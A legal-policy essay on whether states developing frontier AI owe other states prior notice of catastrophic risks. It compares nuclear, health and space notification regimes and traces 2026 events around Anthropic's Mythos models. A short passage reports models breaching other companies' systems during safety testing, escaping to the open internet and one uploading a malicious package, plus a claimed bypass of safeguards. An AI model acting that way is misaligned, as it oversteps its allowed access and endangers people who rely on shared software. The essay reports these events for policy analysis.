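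The International Court of Justice distinguished climate change from ordinary transboundary harm because it results from activities in all states, which makes every country a source as well as a victim. Frontier AI comes from a few countries, chiefly the United States and China. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that most states lacked the capacity to build AI weapons or a superintelligence, and most still cannot train a frontier system. If 190 states each had to notify the other 189 about their emissions, one round would take 35,910 notices, whereas two states of origin notifying all the others about AI would send 378.

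AI development also consists of identifiable projects. A training run has an operator, a location and a starting date, so a government can require an assessment before it begins. No single power station could cause catastrophic climate change, and emissions come from so many sources that the International Court of Justice allowed states to assess many of them through general procedures. There is less reason to allow this for a handful of exceptionally powerful AI systems, because a single project could cause a global catastrophe.

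Location can still make it hard to identify the state of origin. If a company based in one country trains its system in another, both countries may claim authority. The International Law Commission gives priority to the country where the activity takes place, so a state that merely rents out a data centre could become the state of origin for a system it knows little about. After release, copies may run anywhere. Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link some harmful systems to any jurisdiction, and suggests a worldwide requirement that every AI system remain traceable to an identifiable owner.

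AI has no body of agreed scientific findings comparable to the one on climate change. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it called "comprehensive and authoritative restatements of the best available science". It held that states must take greater care where generally recognised evidence shows that harm is highly probable. The United Nations has created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, according to Just Security, but a new panel cannot quickly acquire the standing that climate scientists built up over decades. The preamble to the Institut de Droit International (2025) resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction gives scientific institutions an "indispensable" role in determining objectively what counts as a risk. Without an institution whose findings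 all governments accept, each state of origin will tend to rely on its own experts.

A state must still look for evidence. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need, and it expects more from states with greater means. The states that host frontier AI companies are among the richest in the world, and can demand test results that nobody else has. They would therefore find it hard to argue that the science is too uncertain for them to act.

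The risk from frontier AI has an identifiable source, like the smelter in *Trail Smelter*, but its effects could be global, like those of climate change. The usual notification procedure suits the source, since there is a project to assess and a government to send the notice, but it is not suited to so many recipients.

### Three readings of the duty

One reading accepts the full argument that if a properly assessed AI project carries a small chance of worldwide disaster, all states are affected and each is entitled to notice. This reading follows the wording of Article 2 most closely and does not exempt the most dangerous projects. But it would give every government, including hostile ones, technical details of those projects and a right to consultation. No state has accepted such an obligation.

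The Articles require a specific activity that endangers a state, but the danger need not be specific to that state. The other extreme is to treat no state as affected until someone shows a specific threat to it, which would keep the list of states to notify short. Supporters of this reading could point to the Court's statement in the climate opinion that harm to a particular state must be established case by case, and to the Commission's insistence that a state demanding notice have more than a vague apprehension. But Maroz notes that environmental law and the law of due diligence generally use the word "risk", while the UN Charter uses "threat", and concludes that the two reflect different degrees of probability. Waiting for a threat would apply a test that belongs to the Security Council's emergency powers, and the system might already be running by the time a government could prove one.

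On a sensible version of this reading, a state of origin could insist on evidence about the particular system before accepting that any state is affected, such as a test in which the system gave expert-level help with a pathogen. But this only repeats the requirement that the project carry a real risk. Such evidence would show a danger to every country the disease could reach.

On a third reading, all states are affected but the duty takes a collective form, such as notice through a common channel and consultation through representatives. This stays close to the wording of Article 2 without requiring 190 sets of talks. It also fits the Court's view that states must meet a universal danger through co-ordinated action, and gives a state of origin some control over sensitive details. This reading is the most convincing of the three for an AI system that could cause a pandemic or escape control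 worldwide. If a system threatens only the computer networks of particular countries, ordinary notice to those countries is enough.

The collective reading is still partly a proposal, because Article 8 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state and does not mention notifying an organisation instead. Unless another rule permits that, a government that accepts it has put every state at risk must still notify each one.

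## Can notice to an international body replace notice to each state?

The International Law Commission comes closest to an answer in its commentary to Article 12, on exchanging information. States normally exchange this information directly, because hazardous activities usually involve only a few of them. But when the information "might affect a large number of States", they may use other routes, such as "competent international organizations". Those routes would suit an AI system that could start a pandemic. However, Article 12 applies only once an activity is under way, and notice before authorisation falls under Article 8.

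### From exchanging information to giving notice

The commentary to Article 8 leaves states "free to decide how they wish to inform" those likely to be affected. The International Law Commission assumes that governments will generally contact each other directly, but it also allows a state to send notice through a third state, so an international organisation could presumably pass on a notice too. The notifying state would not have met its duty, however, if the intermediary failed to pass the notice on to the states likely to be affected.

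The reason for using organisations under Article 12 applies just as well before an activity starts, because a ministry that would struggle to send monitoring data to 190 governments would also struggle to send them risk assessments. The purpose is similar too, since the Commission wants information under Article 12 to arrive early enough for states to consult about precautions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about letting notice to an international body replace notice to each state. Unlike a routine exchange of data, notice under Article 8 starts the waiting period, so it matters when each government received it and whether it can reply. The Commission also seems to have regarded organisations as helpers rather than recipients of notice. The emergency rule in the Watercourses Convention requires states to warn both other states and international organisations, but when the Commission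 modelled Article 17 on that rule, it kept only the duty to warn states.

Article 4 gives international organisations a part in prevention by requiring states to seek their help "as necessary". States with enough expertise of their own may not have to ask at all. One state may ask for help even if the others do not, but the Articles do not oblige an organisation to respond, and it can do so only as its own constitution allows. A small country with no AI specialists could use this provision to find someone to explain a technical assessment, but only once it had received the assessment.

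An earlier draft, proposed by the Commission's special rapporteur, Julio Barboza, in a 1990 United Nations report, went further. It covered activities that might harm more than one state, or whose victims the state of origin could not precisely identify. In either case, "an international organization with competence in that area shall also be notified", and it would receive the same technical information as the affected states. Barboza reasoned that once several states were at risk, the matter was no longer a series of bilateral relationships and became a "public interest".

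Under Barboza's draft, the organisation would follow its own rules on what to do next. If it had none, it would use its good offices to encourage co-operation, arrange joint or separate meetings and, if it could, give technical help to states that asked for it. Barboza thought this help would be especially useful to developing countries that could not assess the danger themselves.

Because of the word "also", the state of origin would still have had to directly notify any state it could identify. If it could identify none, the organisation would have been the only recipient, at least at first. The duty was weak. Barboza doubted that existing practice included penalties for failing to notify, and under his draft an affected state could bring proceedings only if harm occurred. The 2001 Articles contain no equivalent clause, so a state of origin cannot cite them to argue that notifying an organisation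 is enough.

*Corfu Channel* suggests a similar combination of general and individual notice. The ICJ held that Albania should have announced the minefield for the benefit of shipping in general, and should also have warned the British warships as they approached. An announcement would have helped captains Albania could not identify, but Albania would still have had to warn the ships it could see.

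### Warnings after something has gone wrong

Most of the notification systems governments have built deal with emergencies. The one for nuclear accidents followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union made no public announcement until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty on early warning, which is reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

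The duty falls on the state with jurisdiction or control over the reactor or other facility. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and be significant for another state's radiological safety. The state must "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also notify the IAEA itself.

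The first notice covers the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state of origin must then promptly report what it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather affecting its spread, and the protective measures taken. It must also send updates as the emergency develops.

The IAEA must immediately warn all parties to the treaty, all its member states, relevant organisations, and any other state that is or may be physically affected. A country that may be affected should therefore receive the warning even if it has joined neither the treaty nor the IAEA. The IAEA has to supply the later technical details only to parties, members and organisations that ask, so a country outside both cannot demand them from it. The state of origin must still send those details to every affected state, directly or through the IAEA.

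Every party must keep a contact point available at all times, and an affected party can ask the state of origin for more information or for consultations. The state of origin must respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". These consultations take place after the accident, so they concern how to limit the radiological consequences rather than whether to build the reactor.

The state of origin can thus fulfil its whole duty of first notification with a single message to the IAEA. This is acceptable because the IAEA must pass the message on. It also protects countries that the state of origin has overlooked, since the IAEA informs far more states than those at obvious risk. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the treaty has 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are organisations, including the World Health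 Organization.

The IAEA can pass on a notice only if someone sends one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were responsible, and no state gave notice of an accident. Countries downwind had to use their own instruments to establish that the concentrations over Europe were too low to harm health. Because the concentrations were so low, the release may have fallen below the treaty's threshold for notice.

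The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, make the World Health Organization (WHO) the main recipient of notices about outbreaks. The WHO adopted the current version in 2005 and has since amended it. A government assesses whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, but it need not notify other countries. States must also share information on unexpected or unusual events whatever their origin, so the rules cover engineered diseases.

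The WHO must send other states the information they need to respond to a health risk, as soon as possible and in confidence. But unless the government that notified it agrees, the WHO generally may not release what that government reported until a further condition is met, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of an international emergency. The delay exists because a government may report sooner if its report does not immediately lead other countries to close their borders. But it also means that a country at risk may learn of the outbreak later than it would have from a direct notice.

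The WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as news reports. It can ask a government to verify a report, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses to co-operate and the danger justifies it, the WHO can share what it knows with other states. Direct notice under the ILC Articles has no such safeguard, because it depends entirely on the state of origin.

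Three outbreaks show where delays can arise. The first known cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The regulations then in force did not require a report because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and this gap was one reason for the 2005 revision. The new rules did not prevent a delay over Covid-19. The WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster from a public statement by local authorities on 31 December 2019, asked China for information the next day, and received it on 3 January. In the West African Ebola epidemic, Guinea reported its outbreak in March 2014 and the WHO publicised it quickly, but did not declare an international emergency until August. Other governments had heard about the disease in time but had no clear signal of how serious it was.

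### When nobody knows which state will be hit

Nuclear accidents and outbreaks begin in a known place, but it can be hard to predict where a falling satellite will land. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Its orbit passed over most of the inhabited world, and a small error in predicting the time of re-entry could move the predicted landing site by thousands of kilometres. Dozens of countries were therefore at risk before it fell, though only one or a few would be harmed.

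The United States had been tracking the satellite and privately alerted Canada and other allies in the days before it came down. Canada later complained that the Soviet Union had given it no warning. According to *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025), Canada based its claim partly on the 1972 treaty on liability for damage by space objects. It also relied on a general duty to take the measures needed to prevent and reduce the harmful consequences of such damage.

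The same year, the UN General Assembly endorsed a formal study of safety measures for nuclear-powered spacecraft, according to *Nuclear Power Sources* by the UN's space office (UNOOSA). The study eventually led to the General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992), which are not binding but are unusual in covering both the period before launch and emergencies.

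If a satellite malfunctions and radioactive material may return to Earth, Principle 5 requires the launching state to inform the "States concerned" as soon as it knows of the fault. It must send the same information to the UN Secretary-General. The information includes the data needed to predict where the satellite will land, and the type and amount of radioactive material likely to reach the ground. The launching state must send updates more often as re-entry approaches, so that countries no longer in danger can be ruled out and the rest can prepare.

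Under Principle 6, other states may ask for more information or for consultations without showing that they are affected. Under Principle 7, every state with tracking equipment should share what it knows with the Secretary-General and the state concerned. If Principle 7 had applied in 1978, the United States should have shared its tracking data with the United Nations as well as with its allies.

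Dasgupta and Gupta propose that any state that knows of an impending disaster should have to notify the international community, even if the danger comes from somewhere else. They argue that international law is developing such a duty, but concede that the present rules are piecemeal and mostly non-binding, and that states often share this kind of information voluntarily. The duty would help most when the state of origin stays silent. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in another country's AI system would be in much the same position as the American trackers, and could more easily report the flaw to one organisation than find and persuade every country at risk.

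### Notice before an activity begins

An emergency warning helps other states protect themselves, while prior notice is supposed to help them influence the decision. The 1992 principles show that the two can work very differently, even for the same satellite. Before launch, the launching state must carry out a thorough safety assessment and publish the results, with an approximate launch date if feasible. It must also tell the Secretary-General how other states can obtain the results.

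Nobody has to send the assessment to individual governments, which is reasonable when the satellite might fall almost anywhere. But the right to request consultations in Principle 6 covers only the emergency information in Principle 5, and the principles set no minimum interval between publication and launch. A government could read the assessment the day before the launch and have no procedure under the principles for objecting.

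Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, too, reports on monitoring and planned activities can go to an organisation instead of individual recipients. Article 198, however, requires urgent warnings to go to the states likely to be affected "as well as" the competent organisations. The International Law Commission cites the Convention as an example of treaties that let states share information either directly or through an organisation, but that example concerns research on pollution, which does not commit anyone to a decision.

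The 2023 agreement on high seas biodiversity (the BBNJ agreement) comes closer to the customary procedure. It entered into force in January 2026 and provides for a clearing-house, an open online platform run by the agreement's secretariat. A state planning an activity that might harm marine life beyond national jurisdiction first decides whether a full environmental impact assessment is needed. If it decides against one, it must publish the information behind that decision on the platform, and other parties have 40 days to register their views. This resembles the "second look" under Article 11 of the ILC Articles, except that other countries do not have to discover the project themselves.

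If a full assessment goes ahead, the planning state must give public notice through the clearing-house and the secretariat. It must let all states comment before it decides whether to authorise the activity, with particular attention to those potentially most affected. States can comment while the scope of the assessment is still open and again when a draft report is ready. The planning state must consider substantive comments and respond to or address them, though it keeps the final decision. It may withhold confidential information, but the published documents must show that it has done so.

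This procedure gives every state early notice and a way to reply, without 190 sets of letters. It is not quite consultation as the ILC Articles describe it, because a written answer can end the exchange, whereas Article 9 requires the states to look for an acceptable solution together. Governments also have to watch a website, which is manageable for a large foreign ministry but harder for one whose few staff must also follow fisheries, shipping and climate negotiations. The agreement does call for targeted and proactive public notification when small island developing states are involved, but it is too new for anyone to know whether this works.

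*Pulp Mills* is an older precedent, though it involved only two countries. The 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify Argentina through their joint river commission, and the ICJ noted that the impact assessments had not reached Argentina that way. Governments can thus agree to require that prior notice go through a body and still keep a waiting period and negotiations. But both countries had seats on the commission, so neither could be left out of a notice sent through it.

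### Does the body add to direct notice or replace it?

The same organisation can have very different functions depending on whether a treaty joins the recipients with "and" or with "or".

| Rule | When it applies | Required recipients | Role of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, Article 2 | Emergency | Affected states and the IAEA | Can replace direct notice, because the IAEA must pass it on |
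| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | Emergency | WHO | Replaces direct notice, but may hold information back at first |
| Space principles, Principle 5 | Emergency | States concerned and the UN Secretary-General | Adds to direct notice |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 198 | Emergency | States likely to be affected and competent organisations | Adds to direct notice |
| Space principles, Principle 4 | Before launch | The public, with directions sent to the Secretary-General | Helps states find a published assessment |
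| Law of the Sea Convention, Articles 205 and 206 | Monitoring and planned activities | The public or competent organisations | Can replace publication |
| BBNJ agreement, Article 32 | Before authorisation | The public, including all states | Provides a common channel for notice and comments |

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is one of the clearest examples of letting states notify an international body instead of each other. Article V requires them to tell other parties or the UN Secretary-General about anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. In December 2021, as Dasgupta and Gupta recount, China sent the Secretary-General a note about two close encounters between its space station and American Starlink satellites. The note put the complaint on record for every government, but it could not have prevented either encounter because the station had already had to manoeuvre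 out of the way.

These texts tend to require direct notice when the danger is urgent and the state of origin can identify the countries at risk. Governments more readily accept publication or a common channel when the activity is only planned or the group at risk is very large. Frontier AI that has not yet been authorised falls into the second category, which supports giving notice through an international body. But states negotiated most of these rules for particular dangers, so the rules are evidence of what states find workable, not proof that customary law already lets a state of origin notify only an international organisation.

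The confidentiality allowed in the health system is a poor model for prior notice of AI projects. Holding back a report may encourage governments to disclose outbreaks, and the WHO can release the information if the disease starts to spread. But if an international body kept the assessment of an AI project confidential until the danger became visible, other states would learn of it too late to influence the decision.

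### When notice through a body would be enough

The customary duty to notify exists so that affected states can learn of a risk and help decide on precautions. Notice to an international body should satisfy that duty if it leaves those states in substantially the same position as direct notice would. For that, the body must pass the notice on promptly, every state must have access to it, and there must be a way for states to be consulted.

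*Prompt transmission* means that the body must pass the notice on without waiting for the state of origin's permission. The IAEA's duty to do so "forthwith" is a better model than the WHO's conditional release. A body might reasonably take a few days to check that a notice is complete. But if the six-month waiting period in Article 8 began when the body received the file, and the body then spent five months reviewing the assessment, the affected states would have only one month to respond. The period should therefore start when states receive the notice.

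The state of origin should also remain responsible for ensuring that the notice reaches affected states. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ refused to count the companies' disclosures because the duty to inform rested on Uruguay. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse itself by saying it had given the assessment to an organisation and assumed the organisation would forward it. If the government learned that the notice had not been forwarded, due diligence would require it to contact the affected states itself.

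If an AI project endangers every country, a body that informs only its members will miss some affected states, even if its membership is large. Members can also leave; the United States, for example, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. The nuclear treaty requires the IAEA to warn affected states, including those that have joined neither the treaty nor the IAEA. A body that handled AI notices would need a similar rule and an up-to-date contact in every government.

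Access also has to include enough information to be useful. Article 14 of the ILC Articles lets the state of origin withhold information vital to national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property. The International Law Commission calls this a narrow exception and still requires the state to provide as much information as possible, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. An international body could send that description to every government and let a small group of cleared experts examine the dangerous details, such as how a system helps someone make a pathogen.

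This would be safer than sending the full file to 190 governments, and more informative for the many that could not evaluate the raw test results themselves. But it works only if those governments trust the experts. If the state of origin chose the panel, they would still be relying on that state's judgement, which is the problem that access to the assessment is meant to solve.

*A route to consultation* means that a government can reply and expect the state of origin to address its points. Article 9 does not require a separate meeting with each state that asks to be consulted. Barboza's United Nations report provided for joint meetings at the request of any state concerned. Governments with similar objections could present them together, and the state of origin could answer once, in writing or in person, before deciding.

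Joint talks would not suit every concern. A country might need to explain that a weakness in its hospitals or power grid makes it unusually vulnerable, and it would be unwise to do so in front of 189 others. It should be able to ask for a private meeting, because a state of origin cannot remove the customary right to consultation by changing how it delivers notice.

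## Who is told about dangerous AI systems today, and which body could receive notice?

No organisation yet has the role of receiving notice about dangerous frontier AI systems. At the end of 2026, governments hear about a dangerous foreign system mainly from the company that built it, and the company largely decides whom to tell first. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public.

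### How Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Every country uses software of this kind, so a criminal with the model could have done damage almost anywhere.

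Anthropic therefore gave the model first to organisations that could repair the software. On 7 April it named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Before the launch, Anthropic had already briefed senior US government officials, including some at the national cybersecurity agency, on what the model could do in attack and defence, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

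Britain also had early access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results within six days of the announcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later the government sent an open letter to British business leaders.

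Most of Europe knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies, of which only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to test it. The Decoder attributes the gap with Britain to technical capacity. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, whereas the European Union's AI Office had struggled to fill key posts. A company has a practical reason to go first to a government that can tell it something useful about its model, but a country's expertise does not reliably show how much danger it is in.

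Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states quickly demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used daily, The Next Web reported. The OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in early May, European and Swiss authorities were assessing the threat to critical infrastructure while access remained restricted. That month, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. OpenAI, meanwhile, was in talks to give the Commission access to a similar model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

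The US government also influenced who got access to Anthropic's Mythos. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. By 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Japan gained access around the same time, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), as did a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos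 AI Model* (2026).

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them without a licence. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic cut off every customer, American or foreign, to comply, but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

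A week later, ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had been promised, although at least two American firms kept the older preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after the first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so the delay with Mythos was not inevitable.

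### Notice from a company and notice from a state

Most of these complaints were about access to the model, which is different from notice of its risks. A health ministry can ask its hospitals to update their software without using Mythos. Anthropic told every government that the danger existed when it made its public announcement on 7 April. It did not tell them which of their own systems were vulnerable or give them a say in the precautions.

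The announcement also came from a company, and under the reasoning in *Pulp Mills*, a company's disclosures do not count as notice from the state. If the United States owed other states notice of Mythos, even a flawless briefing by Anthropic would not have met that duty. The US government received a briefing before the launch, but there is no public sign that it passed an assessment to any other government. Its best-known act towards foreign states, the June letter, restricted what they could use. A state can control exports and still meet the duty to notify, because that duty covers information about a danger, not the technology itself. But if American agencies needed time to strengthen their defences, other countries' agencies presumably did too.

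Whether the United States owed notice is debatable. For harm to occur, someone would have had to obtain the model and misuse it, and Anthropic had restricted access to prevent that. A lawyer for the US government could argue that the remaining risk was below the threshold for notice. An assessment by the state should settle that point, but the United States had no general requirement to make one. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the executive order of 2 June as creating a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models. According to Axios, the order explicitly avoids licensing.

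Under the ILC Articles, notice must come before authorisation, and Article 6 requires states to have a system for authorising hazardous activities. A US developer needs no such permission to train a frontier model, so there is no authorisation decision to trigger the notification procedure. The June letter shows that the US government can stop a release when it wants to, so it is hard to argue that these projects are outside its control.

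India seems to have understood that the US government controlled access to Project Glasswing. In July a senior official said that India was talking to its "American counterparts" about access, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The official estimated that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its security testing with models it already had.

The international body that has come closest to receiving notice is the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to explain the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. In May the company was preparing to brief the board's finance ministries and central banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. A spokesperson for the board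 told Reuters that it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. The members include China, as FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks* notes, so the plan did not exclude America's main rival. But no rule required the briefing, most governments do not belong to the board, and it has no responsibility for hospitals or power grids.

### What the law makes companies report

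The EU's AI Act contains the rule closest to advance notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations of training computation, or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore be due before training ends. The Commission could enforce its rules on the riskiest models from 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that nobody in Europe can buy. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises this question about Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. But under EU guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service offered in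 the EU, or affects the rights of people there.

Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, allows two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which acts for 27 states, but the Act does not require the Commission to warn states outside the EU.

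California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports to that state.

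Under international law, the conduct of California's government counts as conduct of the United States. The United States would therefore have difficulty claiming ignorance of a danger that had been reported only to a California office. But a U.S. state cannot run its own foreign policy, so someone in the federal government would still have to read the report and decide to tell other countries.

Some of these rules also apply too late. Gomez and Machado's main concern in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* is that the developer who first sees a problem often cannot see the harm it causes elsewhere. If the law requires notice only once harm is confirmed, the warning may come too late to prevent it. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

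Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when to alert other countries. An assessor first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that the incident is within scope, which excludes, for example, military use. Three events trigger an immediate international alert without proof of harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its system. For anything else, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a wider pattern and rates the harm on a five-level scale. Less severe incidents can still qualify if containing them requires help from other countries or if they have irreversible effects across borders. A near miss can also justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers may share.

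Several incidents in 2026 would have tested the near-miss rule. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library used by programmers around the world. Any government could read these public disclosures, but each company chose what to include and when to publish.

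Governments have two further channels. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but no member has to tell the others about a dangerous model. Article 25 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does require parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. A catastrophe would certainly affect human rights, but the article sets no deadline, and parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

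### What governments and companies promised in 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). More people inside and around these companies should therefore learn of a danger early, but these measures do not create a channel for notifying other governments.

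The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, provides for shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Neither the United States nor China, the two main states of origin, signed it. An alert about an incident also comes too late to influence a decision to train or release a system.

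Britain wants to involve both countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks as well as incidents. If disclosure of risks meant telling other states before a system was running, the compact would come closer to the customary duty than anything agreed in 2026. But it is only a proposal, and most states are represented in the G20 only through the European Union or the African Union, if at all.

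On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A framework open to every state could include a rule on who must be notified about dangerous AI systems, but governments have yet to negotiate one.

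The US government has resisted binding rules. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The vice president had praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser at the time of the June order, wanted to avoid licensing because he thought it would let the biggest developers capture their regulators. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

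The strongest argument for this position is the delay that notice would cause. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A six-month pause for notice would use at least half of that lead, and possibly all of it, while a rival state that ignored the rule kept developing its own models. Defenders would also get new tools later. A government that believes its security depends on staying ahead has good reason to refuse such a pause.

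That argument works against the waiting period in the ILC Articles, which the ICJ has not recognised as custom, but it is much weaker against notice itself. A state that sends notice keeps the final decision, and an official could prepare a short notice while the company ran its tests. The administration also doesn't object to delay in principle, since it tried to persuade Anthropic to pause a release in June before it blocked foreign access. Its concern about regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with keeping its framework for testing models private. Critics told Nolan that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

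### The secrecy objection

A notice to all states also goes to rivals and to governments that might misuse it. A list of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, with instructions for exploiting them, would be ready to use in an attack. People running a weapons programme could learn from a report on biological risk which steps an AI system makes easier. Even a vague notice can save a competitor effort by revealing that a method works.

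Article 14 of the ILC Articles partly answers this objection. It lets a state withhold details from a notice to protect national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property, but it does not let the state stay silent about the risk. For a frontier AI system, the state could withhold the weights, the training methods and the names of unpatched programs, but it would have to describe the danger and how far the harm might extend.

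The drafters were thinking of a state that protects its own interests, and they did not list danger to everyone else as a ground for withholding information. Instructions for making a pathogen are also not obviously an industrial secret. A state of origin could argue that a pandemic would threaten its national security too, and that the duty of prevention cannot require it to spread information that makes the harm more likely. Both arguments are sound as long as the state withholds only the dangerous details.

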